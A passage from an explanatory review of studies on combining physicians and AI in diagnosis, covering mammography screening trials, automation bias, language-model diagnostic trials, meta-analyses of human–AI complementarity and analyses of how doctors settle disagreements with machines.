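There are some reasons to trust the adjustment. The researchers chose the method after testing several on simulated data with the same bias, and when they applied it to a made-up intervention with no effect, it correctly showed almost none. But the adjustment only distinguished images tagged "normal" from those without the tag. Among the untagged images, 3.7% in the AI group scored above the upper threshold, compared with 3.3% in the control group, so the AI group's untagged images may have been slightly more suspicious from the start. Some readers in the control group had also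 seen from the list that an image had no "normal" tag, so they were not working entirely without the machine.

The alerts give more direct evidence that the machine corrected some human mistakes. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist may have caught some of them. Radiologists in the AI group also corrected the machine, finding 20 cancers in images it had tagged "normal".

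A larger share of the extra cancers were in situ (confined to the milk ducts) in PRAIM than in MASAI. PRAIM's adjusted rate for these cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2, could be due to chance. Overdiagnosis is therefore a greater worry in PRAIM, and the study had no figures for interval cancers to weigh against this risk. Like MASAI, it had no machine-alone group.

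### The machine as the only reader

In both studies at least one radiologist looked at every image. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the images tagged "normal". Reading would have fallen by 56.7%, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% above the control group's, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

A Spanish trial tested a similar process on 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024. Each mammogram went through ordinary double reading and, separately, a process in which the machine cleared low-risk images and two radiologists read the rest with its help. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the machine labelled 19,917 mammograms normal, nearly two-thirds of the total. Ordinary double reading found 198 cancers and recalled 4.8% of women.

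AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the process with the machine found about 30 more cancers (15%) but also recalled more than 200 extra women (nearly 15%). The share of recalled women who had cancer stayed the same. Every woman also had ordinary double reading, so no one in the trial relied on the machine alone.

There is less evidence for letting the machine judge every image. An earlier Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, found that the machine alone did about as well as two radiologists, as AuntMinnie reported in 2023. In the British evaluation of Google's system, which used 115,973 past mammograms and 39 months of follow-up, the machine alone found 54.1% of cancers and the first radiologist found 43.7%. The machine's specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% against 95.2%. In a simulation, using the machine in place of the second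 radiologist increased detection by 17.7% and cut reading time by 32%.

Given these results, complementarity is harder to achieve, because a new combination of radiologist and machine may have to beat a machine that is as accurate as two radiologists. The machine in Leibig and colleagues' combination was less accurate than one radiologist.

### Effects on the readers

Routing doesn't remove the risk of automation bias if radiologists also see the machine's rating. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The drop from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers, cited earlier from *Augmentation or erosion*, comes from this experiment. Less experienced readers did even worse with the wrong suggestions. The 82% is for readings with correct suggestions and the 46% for readings with wrong ones,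 so the drop is larger than the harm compared with reading unaided.

In both MASAI and PRAIM, radiologists saw the machine's most specific advice only after they had looked at the image. This may be why they rejected so much of it, including just over half of the alerts they saw in PRAIM. Only later follow-up can show whether any of those rejections were mistakes.

The machine's reassurance is harder to guard against, because radiologists in both studies saw it at the start. PRAIM's radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on images tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on images with neither a tag nor an alert. Most of that difference could be justified, since the tagged images were easier. But radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged images, while the control group found 25 among 107,164. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found about 36. The tag may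 have made radiologists less careful, although with so few cancers the difference could also be chance or reflect which radiologists used the AI viewer. Even if the tag led radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the alerts led to 204 diagnoses.

Doctors who work with a machine for a long time may also become worse at working without one. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies, which examine the bowel with a camera, at Polish centres that had begun using AI to point out polyps. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in a smaller share of patients after the centres introduced it than before.

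The doctors may have lost some skill or stopped looking as hard, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The patients may have been different in the second period, or the doctors busier. The colonoscopies done without AI once it was available may also have been an unusual selection, as were the images read without AI in PRAIM. A stronger test would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for several months and others to continue without it, then compare how well both groups did unaided.

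MASAI is only a weak test of whether using the machine makes radiologists worse at reading without it, because the same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. If their unaided reading had got worse, they would have found fewer cancers in the control group, and the machine's advantage would have looked too large. In the interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, ordinary double reading found 5.1 cancers per 1,000. The final counts imply a rate of about 4.6 for the control group's remaining 12,800 women, while the rate with the machine rose from 6.1 to about 7.2. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to use the machine and coming to trust it more. The fall in the control group amounts to about six cancers, which could easily be due to chance.

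## Language models and physicians: assistant or independent second opinion

A doctor working out why a patient is ill has thousands of diagnoses to choose from. A language model can answer in the same form as the doctor, with a written list of possible diagnoses and the reasons for each, whereas screening software gives a mammogram one score. The doctor can consult the model while thinking (advice), or the two can write lists without seeing each other's and a formula can merge them (fusion). Advice from language models has usually produced augmentation at best, while the largest test of fusion found complementarity.

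### Fifty doctors with and without GPT-4

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work with or without GPT-4. About half were fully qualified and the rest were in training, and nearly all worked in internal medicine. Both groups could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. Eric Horvitz, one of CrowdSynth's designers, was among the researchers.

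The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, each based on a real patient and including the history, examination and laboratory results. The cases had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. For each one, the physicians filled in a grid that graders marked without knowing who had written it:

| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Three possible diagnoses | Up to 1 for each |
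| Findings that support each diagnosis | Up to 2 for each |
| Findings that count against each diagnosis | Up to 2 for each |
| Final diagnosis | 2 for the best answer, 1 for a plausible or too general one |
| Next steps, such as further tests | Up to 2 |

This adds up to 19 points, which fits the percentages that Goh and colleagues report. The final diagnosis makes up about a tenth of the total. A physician who chooses the best diagnosis but leaves two of the "counts against" boxes empty gets 15 points, or 79%. One who fills in every box correctly but chooses a plausible but wrong diagnosis gets 18, or 95%.

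The researchers also gave GPT-4 the cases by itself, three times over, using a prompt that they had refined in advance.

| | Physicians without GPT-4 | Physicians with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases completed | 119 | 125 | 18 |
| Median score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Range of the middle half of scores | 63–84% | 66–87% | 82–97% |
| Median time per case | 565 seconds | 519 seconds | – |

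Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher than those without it, after adjustment for differences between cases and between physicians. The 95% confidence interval ran from 4 points lower to 8 points higher, so a modest benefit is still possible. Physicians with GPT-4 were also somewhat more likely to get the final diagnosis right, but both this difference and the difference in time could easily be due to chance.

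GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The confidence interval is wide (2 to 30 points) because the model answered only six different cases. The gap is about 3 points out of 19, which a model could gain by filling in the grid more thoroughly than a doctor with an hour for six cases. It does not show that GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis 16% more often.

Even so, the physicians had access to a tool that could have filled in the grid for them at 92%, and they scored 76%.

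### Why the doctors didn't match the model

Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians didn't know how to prompt GPT-4. A chatbot's advice depends on what the doctor types, whereas in the skin and chest X-ray experiments everyone saw the same prediction for a given image. A doctor who pastes in the whole case and asks for three diagnoses, with the evidence for and against each, will get something close to the answer that scored 92%, while one who only asks what causes a high calcium level will get a textbook list. The physicians in the trial got no training and could use the chatbot however they liked, as in most hospitals.

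If prompting were the main problem, experienced users should have gained more. Physicians who used the chatbot more than once a month scored 5 points higher with GPT-4 than similar physicians without it, while less frequent users gained nothing. This is weak evidence that prompting was the main problem, because the confidence interval for the experienced users runs from 7 points lower to 16 points higher.

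Another explanation is that the physicians may have settled on a diagnosis early and dismissed the model's correct suggestions when they contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion* points out that the trial didn't test this explanation or the one about prompting. The knee-scan radiologists described earlier behaved this way, though they didn't have to write prompts.

The two explanations imply different remedies. Training doctors to write better prompts would help those who never got the model's best answer, but not those who got it and rejected it.

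A companion trial by the same team had a better result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians received five cases and were asked how they would manage the patient, for example which treatment to start and what to tell the family. These questions often have no single right answer, so a panel of experts agreed in advance on what a good response should include. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and spent about two minutes longer on each case. This is augmentation but not complementarity, because physicians with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone.

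It isn't clear why GPT-4 helped more here. Complete answers may score better on management questions, and a chatbot is good at reminding a doctor of things to include. The extra two minutes may also have helped by giving physicians more time to think, which could be useful even without a model.

### Making both sides commit to an answer

In the 2025 preprint *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised controlled trial, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried to remove both obstacles by setting the order of work in advance. They cite the result of Goh and colleagues' trial as their reason for the study. They wrote standing instructions for a customised version of GPT-4, so the 70 participating clinicians didn't need to know how to prompt it.

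The clinician and the model each assessed the case. The model then described where the two assessments agreed and disagreed, commenting on each point, and the clinician gave a final answer. In one version the clinician saw the model's opinion at the start, and in the other the clinician answered first. The researchers scored the answers with the same kind of grid as in the earlier trial.

| | Average score |
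|---|---|
| Clinicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Clinicians who answered first, then saw the model's opinion | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the model's opinion first | 85% |
| Model alone | 90% |

Clinicians scored clearly higher with either procedure than with ordinary resources. The procedures closed about half to two-thirds of the gap between the clinicians' scores and the model's, whereas free use of the chatbot in the earlier trial had closed very little of it. Neither order was reliably better than the other. Neither group's score differed significantly from the model's, and neither group scored higher than it would have by copying the model's answer every time.

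The trial compared a structured procedure for using a language model with using no model, so it can't separate the effect of the order from the effect of showing every clinician the model's complete answer. A third group with an ordinary chatbot would have helped to separate the two. If seeing the complete answer is what matters, a hospital could get most of the benefit by running the model automatically on every case, without asking doctors to write down their own view first.

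Having clinicians answer before they see the model's answer does have one advantage that the scores don't measure. It leaves a record of what they thought without the model, which a hospital would need to find out how often clinicians were right when the model was wrong, and the reverse.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a Chinese study, also had doctors answer first. Its 28 physicians, seven at each of four levels from doctors who had just finished their residency to consultant haematologists, each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases from their admission records. They then saw the diagnoses and reasoning of o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before answering. The less experienced physicians improved, but the specialists did not benefit significantly. Novices also gained most in the skin cancer experiments.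 When the model's output was misleading, physicians often failed to improve or did worse, so diagnosing first doesn't seem to have protected them from the model's errors.

### A faster diagnosis that was no more accurate

The ALLIANCE trial, which Kremer and colleagues reported in a 2026 medRxiv preprint, tested Prof. Valmed, a language model that looks up passages in medical sources before it answers and that European regulators have cleared for medical use. In the trial, 82 physicians diagnosed written rheumatology cases, either with the tool or with their usual search methods. They weren't all rheumatologists. According to the registration, reproduced in DecenTrialz's *Evaluation of a retrieval augmented large language model as a diagnostic copilot*, the trial was also open to doctors trained in internal, emergency or family medicine, dermatology or orthopaedics.

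The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 33.3% of cases with the tool and 35.0% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. RheumNow reports that they averaged 94 seconds per case with the tool and 206 without it. ACDIS's *AI tool quicker, not more accurate than humans when diagnosing rheum disease* adds that the tool's leading diagnosis was also correct in 33.3% of cases.

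The physicians and the tool were almost equally accurate, which should favor combining them. If their errors had been unrelated, at least one of them would have been right on about 57% of cases (100% minus 65% of 66.7%). The true figure was probably lower, since some cases are hard for everyone, but it is unlikely to have been as low as 35%. The assisted physicians' score matches the tool's exactly. They may have accepted its leading diagnosis in most cases, which would also explain how they finished in less than half the time. But they could also have reached the same score by correcting some of the tool's errors and rejecting an equal number of its correct answers.

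Saving time could be worthwhile even without a gain in accuracy, but a difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a real loss of accuracy. The measured time also covers only reading and answering a written case. In a clinic, the doctor would still have to examine the patient and enter the findings into the tool.

### The average gain from advice

*The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of trials like these. The first version covered 15 studies, with 498 physicians and 7,274 case evaluations, and found that language models improved physicians' accuracy by a Hedges' g of 0.20. The latest version covers 42 studies, with an estimate of 0.22.

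Hedges' g expresses a difference in standard deviations, which lets a meta-analysis combine studies that used different scales. A g of 0.22 means that an average physician with a language model would do better than about 59% of physicians without one, compared with 50% if the model made no difference. When Goh and colleagues planned their trial, they expected a standard deviation of about 16 points on their grid. With that standard deviation, a g of 0.22 would be a gain of about 3.6 points, which is compatible with their result. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians, a difference of about one standard deviation.

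The meta-analysis by Tretow and colleagues compares physicians who had a language model with physicians who did not, so it measures only augmentation. The effect varied a good deal between studies, and they couldn't identify the conditions under which assistance works. The wider meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which also covers other fields, includes how the machine scored on its own.

### Merging lists that doctors and models wrote separately

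Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used fusion in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combining diagnoses that people and language models made without seeing each other's answers. The human answers came from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where physicians and medical students from many countries solve written teaching cases. The researchers collected 40,762 differential diagnoses (lists of possible diagnoses, most likely first) for 2,133 cases, and had five language models, including GPT-4, write lists for the same cases.

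Merging free text is harder than averaging probabilities, because one person may write "lupus", another "SLE" and a model "systemic lupus erythematosus". The researchers' software matched each answer to an entry in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary that gives every condition a code, so that different names for the same disease would count together. Each diagnosis then earned points according to its position on each list:

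score of a diagnosis = sum, over all the lists that include it, of 1 ÷ its position on the list

Suppose two physicians and a model each list possible diagnoses for a patient with a rash, tiredness and painful joints. One physician lists lupus, then rheumatoid arthritis. The other lists parvovirus infection, then SLE. The model lists rheumatoid arthritis, systemic lupus erythematosus, then Lyme disease.

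| | Physician A | Physician B | Model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lupus | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 0.5 | – | 1 | 1.5 |
| Parvovirus infection | – | 1 | – | 1.0 |
| Lyme disease | – | – | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Lupus ranks first overall, although only one of the three contributors put it first. The result can depend on the weight given to each contributor. If the model's points counted double, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis would tie at 2.5.

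This kind of scoring works because physicians who miss the diagnosis tend to name different diseases. Each wrong answer therefore earns few points, while the correct answer earns points from several lists. The scoring fails when contributors make the same mistake, which is more likely with two language models that learned from much of the same text than with a model and a physician.

Zöller and colleagues found complementarity: mixed groups of physicians and models were more accurate than single physicians, groups of physicians, single models and groups of models. The comparison with groups of models matters because pooling improves accuracy even when no human is involved. *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), which used 200 cases from the same platform, reported that a single model's list was right 59.0% of the time on average, and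 a list merged from three models 75.3%. If the mixed groups had beaten only single models, their advantage might have come from their size. An earlier study by He and colleagues, which merged a crowd's labels with GPT-4's, had a similar result.

The models were more accurate than the physicians on average, and groups of models outperformed about 85% of individual physicians. But physicians correctly diagnosed many of the cases that the models missed, and the models also caught diagnoses that physicians missed. Adding even one model to a group of physicians substantially improved the group's accuracy, as did adding physicians to a group of models. Combining physicians and models helped across medical specialties and levels of experience.

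The evidence doesn't quite show that fusion works and advice doesn't, because the studies differed in design. The advice trials tested one physician at a time on a handful of long cases, and graded most of them on written reasoning. Zöller and colleagues often had several physicians for each short case, and scored only whether the right disease was on the list. A fair comparison would give the same doctors the same cases and model, then compare their final decisions after advice with the result of merging their first answers with the model's.

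There is still good reason to expect fusion to do better when a doctor and a model are similarly accurate. A doctor who sees a model's confident, well-written answer may drop a weak suspicion without mentioning it, whereas a formula still counts a suspicion at the bottom of the doctor's list.

As with the groups of skin-lesion raters, a drawback is that this approach takes up physicians' time. The formula also ranks diagnoses without explaining why, so someone still has to decide what to do when it ranks first a diagnosis that the treating doctor ranked fourth.

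### Stronger models

Zöller and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier, and adding physicians' diagnoses to a model's may help much less once the model is far more accurate than the physicians. In October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's study of its Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which has several copies of a language model act as a panel of doctors, proposing diagnoses, challenging each other and choosing which tests to order.

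The test is closer to a consultation than a written case is. The doctor or the system starts with a short summary and has to ask for everything else. A separate language model reveals a finding only in response to a specific question, and every visit and medical test has a price. Most of the published discussion concerns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 patients who came to an emergency department and were admitted to hospital. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) reports that the system, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the journal cases and 80.3% of the emergency cases, compared with 36.1% and 46.8% for general physicians. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the system's investigations also cost less than the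 physicians' did.

The size of the gap between the system and physicians depends partly on what resources the physicians could use. When Microsoft announced the system in 2025, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) described it as more than four times as accurate as experienced physicians, with a score of up to 85% on the journal cases. According to Medical Economics, those physicians had to work without textbooks, colleagues or AI tools. In the 2026 results, physicians were right 22% of the time without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and the internet, which reduced the system's advantage from nearly four times their accuracy to a little over twice. The physicians were still generalists, and WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) notes that they weren't specialists working together. In a hospital, a generalist with one of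 these cases would refer the patient or ask a colleague.

The published scores are for physicians and machine separately, so they don't show what a combination would achieve. They do limit how much a combination could add. The following table works out the overlap on the assumption that the system's errors and a generalist's are unrelated:

| | Journal cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 30.0% | 37.6% |
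| Only the system right | 53.2% | 42.7% |
| Only the physician right | 6.1% | 9.2% |
| Both wrong | 10.7% | 10.5% |
| Oracle ceiling | 89.3% | 89.5% |

On these figures, a combination could still gain up to 6 to 9 points over the system alone. But when only one of the two was right, the system would be the right one about 90% of the time on the journal cases and 82% on the emergency cases. To beat the system alone, a combination would have to choose correctly between them more often than that. Doctors who receive advice have rarely judged a machine's answers so well, and the routing rules that Shi and colleagues tested on language models mostly failed to meet a much lower standard. The possible gain is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because physicians are more likely to be right on the easier cases, which the system also gets right.

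Disagreement between the system and a physician who answers independently could also show which cases most need another test or a specialist's opinion. If their errors were unrelated and they seldom gave the same wrong diagnosis, they would agree on about 30% of the journal cases and almost always be right when they did. On the other 70%, the system would be right about 76% of the time. This wouldn't work if the physician had read the system's answer first, because agreement might only mean that the physician had been persuaded.

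The system would also find it harder to outperform specialists, or several physicians whose answers were combined by a formula. The gain that Zöller and colleagues found may therefore persist for groups of experts after it has disappeared for a lone generalist, but the October study doesn't test this.

### Real patients

Another 2026 study in *Science*, by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, compared physicians with o1 on several sets of written cases and on patients from the hospital's emergency department. *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (Michigan Public, 2026) explains that the researchers graded diagnoses at three points, from the patient's arrival to admission. The model matched the physicians and often outperformed them. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning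 tasks* (epocrates, 2026) suggests that such models may be most useful as a second opinion early on, when little information is available.

These were real patients, but the hospital had already treated them, and the model worked from doctors' and nurses' notes. Much of diagnosis happens before those notes are written, when someone decides what to ask and notices how ill the patient looks. The study also compared the model with physicians and didn't merge their answers. Microsoft plans to test its own system at the same hospital, where it will sort patients in the emergency waiting room by urgency.

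Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, run by Penda Health, in a project with OpenAI. Clinicians worked as usual while AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model, checked the electronic record in the background. It showed a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it had found, and interrupted the clinician only for red. Clinicians made their own decisions before seeing its advice and never had to write a prompt.

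Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The reviewers judged the written records, so part of the improvement could reflect better notes. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report afterwards that they weren't feeling better. No group of patients received the model's diagnosis alone, so the study measures only what the tool added to the clinicians' work. It did so in conditions much closer to ordinary practice than any of the written cases.

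## What the studies show when compared

The studies described so far used different tasks, machines and measures, so their results are hard to compare directly. In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues put the results of 106 experiments on one scale. They looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that had measured the person alone, the machine alone and the two together, and found them in 74 of 5,126 papers. Many experiments tested several versions of a system, so the analysis covered 370 effect sizes. The 106 experiments included Tschandl and colleagues' skin cancer experiment.

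The results are in Hedges' g, and a positive number means that the combination did better:

| Combination compared with | Effect sizes | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 370 | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where that was the person | 121 | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| The better of the two, where that was the machine | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

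On average, these combinations beat the person alone (augmentation) but not the better of the person and the machine (complementarity). They beat both when the person alone was better than the machine, but fell well short of the machine when the machine was better.

The bird and hotel-review tasks from the start of this reference come from one of these experiments and show both results. People with the machine's help scored 90% on the birds, compared with 81% for people alone and 73% for the machine alone. On the reviews they scored 69%, which was better than people alone (55%) but worse than the machine alone (73%). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

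A rough calculation supports this. It assumes that people's errors were unrelated to the machine's and that people kept every answer they shared with it. The two would then disagree on about 36 of every 100 birds, and people must have settled 86% of those disagreements correctly, when they needed 61% to beat the more accurate of the two alone. On the reviews, they would disagree on about 48 of every 100, and people would have settled only 60% correctly, when they needed 69%. The reviews were therefore a slightly harder test, but people were also much worse at choosing between their own answer and the machine's.

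Explaining the machine's answers and showing its confidence are two popular ways of helping people choose, but neither made a reliable difference. Combinations with explanations had an average g of −0.25 against the better party, and those without had −0.21. Combinations that showed the machine's confidence did somewhat better than those that didn't (−0.12 compared with −0.29), but the difference was not statistically significant.

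### How far the average applies

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output. The meta-analysis is therefore mostly about advice, and says little about fusion or routing. Only three experiments divided the work between person and machine in advance, and they had mixed results:

- Therapists assessing patients gave feedback to a machine, which then made the assessment. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for the therapists and 87% for the machine without their feedback.
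- A model sorted images itself when it was more confident in its own answer than in a person's, and passed on the rest. Together they scored 84%, against 67% for people and 75% for the model.
- People edited summaries that a machine had drafted. The results scored 5.5 out of 7, worse than the 5.8 for summaries people wrote alone.

The results also varied widely. Vaccaro and colleagues estimated that 97.7% of the variation came from real differences between experiments rather than from sampling error. The combination beat the better of the two alone in 140 (44%) of the 315 effect sizes that measured accuracy on decision tasks, so the overall average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular system. The type of task explained some of the variation. The average was −0.27 for tasks that involved choosing between options or giving a number, such as diagnosis and labelling, and +0.19 for creating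 something open-ended, such as text, though the second average is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance.

Most of the machines studied are out of date. The average effect size was −0.59 for simple statistical models but −0.02 for deep learning. Another 65 effect sizes came from experiments in which researchers made up the machine's answers instead of using a model. The average also rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to +0.11 for those from 2023, which might suggest that newer systems had solved the problem.

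A second meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers experiments with generative AI, such as language models. It used AI agents to find and read the studies and extract their data. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. The results suggest that people and AI together did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outliers. The second comparison uses only 171 effect sizes because most of the experiments didn't test the AI alone.

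In the newer analysis, the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, although an agent from a different company audited 30 papers and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models it covers are probably well behind current ones. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations did better when people and machines handled different parts of a task, but they tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

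Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about medicine in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*. In studies that tested clinicians, a language model and the two together, the combination did not consistently beat the model alone.

A person and a language model together can still do better than either alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants managed a shop's stock. When they saw a language model's proposed orders, they scored 0.534 on average, about 10% more than the better of person and model working separately (0.484). Everyone, including the model, also had recommendations from a conventional planning algorithm, so the gain came from combining person and model rather than from adding the algorithm.

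### Does choosing the better party bias the comparison?

In each experiment, Vaccaro and colleagues compared the combination with either the people alone or the machine alone, whichever had the higher average score. Choosing the baseline after seeing the scores could bias the comparison against the combination, because the higher of two measured scores is more likely to have been raised by chance. Suppose a person and a machine are each truly right 75% of the time, but chance typically moves each measured score by 3 points. The higher of the two scores will average about 76.7%, so a combination that is also right 75% of the time will look nearly 2 points worse than its baseline.

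This bias is probably too small to explain the main result. It is largest when the person and the machine are equally good, and nearly disappears when one is clearly better. With 50 people in each group and an exact score for the machine, it would lower g by at most about 0.06. It also can't explain why combinations did well where the person was better, since it makes the combination look worse whichever of the two is better.

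Always comparing the combination with the same party, either the person or the machine, avoids the bias, but it doesn't test whether the combination beats the better of the two. Against the machine alone, the average g was +0.30, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.62. This looks encouraging only because it includes experiments in which the machine was much worse than the person and the combination easily beat it. A hospital whose machine is more accurate than its doctors would learn little from those experiments.

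The referees had other objections to the baseline, which Nature Human Behaviour published in its *Peer Review Information*. One referee wrote that pooling the experiments where the person was better with those where the machine was better "masks important information". In response, the researchers analysed the two groups separately and got +0.39 for the first and −0.53 for the second, close to their earlier estimates.

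Another referee objected to judging combinations by their average performance. People supervise machines in high-stakes work mainly to catch rare but serious errors, which barely affect an average. For example, the assisted dermatologists in the clinic study of suspicious moles would count as a failure on this measure, even though they found seven melanomas that the machine had missed. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed that such cases need measures that reflect how harmful each kind of error is.

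### Learning when to trust the machine

People may settle disagreements badly because most experiments give them no chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, checked whether participants in the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis were told the correct answer after each case or set of cases. Only 10 papers included this feedback. In the typical study, participants had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback.

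| Compared with the better of the two | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Experiments in which the machine explained its answers | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% chance of containing the true value under the analysis's assumptions. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check them against the correct answers. Without that feedback, a convincing explanation of a wrong answer may make people more likely to accept it. This could be why explanations made no difference in the original analysis, which averaged results with and without feedback.

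The evidence is limited, however, because the estimate for explanations with feedback comes from 24 effect sizes in four papers. None of the 74 papers reported an experiment that gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the results with feedback may have been better for another reason, such as easier tasks. In three datasets that recorded each case separately, participants learned to follow a more accurate machine when they had useful information about it. But following it more often only brings people closer to its accuracy, and to exceed that they have to learn which of its answers are wrong.

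Feedback is also harder to provide in medicine than in a laboratory. A radiologist who clears a mammogram may not learn for two years that the woman had cancer, and may never find out. Berger and colleagues note that slow or unreliable feedback makes learning difficult. Training on old cases with known outcomes would avoid the wait.

### Disagreements in seven clinical studies

To see how well doctors settle disagreements, researchers need to record their answers both before and after they see the machine's. Campagner and colleagues had these records for their seven clinical studies. The last two columns below, calculated from their counts, compare how often the doctor was right across all disagreements with how often the doctor was right after choosing to overrule the machine:

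| Study | Machine | Doctors' first answer | Machine alone | Final answer | Doctor right, all disagreements | Doctor right, when overruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | Simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 44% | 46% |
| Heart traces | Simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 32% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk in the bowel | Simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 32% | 39% |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | Simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 43% | 49% |
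| Ulcerative colitis | Simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 55% | 59% |
| Spinal X-rays | Real | 79% | 78% | 88% | 52% | 83% |
| Colorectal endoscopy | Real | 77% | 73% | 80% | 58% | 79% |

The final answers were more accurate than either the doctors or the machine alone in the three studies where the doctors were better alone, and in none of the four where the machine was. The meta-analysis shows the same pattern, and arithmetic explains part of it. When the machine is more accurate, it is usually right when the two disagree, so a doctor who overruled it at random would usually be wrong. Doctors in those four studies had to be good at spotting the machine's errors just to match its accuracy.

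The knee radiologists were hardly better than chance at choosing when to overrule the machine. Their own answers were right in 44% of all disagreements and in 46% of those where they kept their answer. The endoscopists in the colorectal study had an easier task, since their own answers were right in 58% of all disagreements, but they also chose well and were right in 79% of the cases where they overruled the machine.

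The full counts for these two studies show where the final answers gained and lost:

| Number of readings | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Kept own answer against the machine: right | 202 | 954 |
| Kept own answer against the machine: wrong | 238 | 251 |
| Switched to the machine's answer: right | 46 | 827 |
| Switched to the machine's answer: wrong | 21 | 540 |
| Both wrong at first, final answer right | 1 | 245 |
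| Both right at first, final answer wrong | 11 | 173 |
| All readings, including those where a shared answer stood | 1,548 | 10,580 |

When the knee radiologists disagreed with the machine, they kept their own answer 440 times. They were right 202 times and the machine was right 238 times, so they got 36 fewer readings right than if they had always accepted its answer. They lost another 10 by changing answers on which they and the machine had agreed. In total, their final answers were right on 1,196 readings, 46 fewer than the machine's 1,242.

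When the endoscopists disagreed with the machine, they kept their own answer 1,205 times and were right 954 times, a net gain of 703 correct readings over the machine. They gained another 72 by changing answers on which they and the machine had agreed, so they finished 775 ahead of the machine. They also finished 359 ahead of their own first answers, with a net gain of 287 from switching to the machine's answer and the same 72 from changing shared answers.

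These sums are the exact condition for complementarity, which Campagner and colleagues proved for any yes-or-no question. It extends their simpler rule about overrides to cases where people change shared answers. First take the number of shared right answers that the person abandons and subtract the number of shared wrong answers that the person corrects. The combination beats both parties if and only if this net loss is smaller than each of two gains:

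- the number of times that siding with the person against the machine was right, minus the number of times it was wrong
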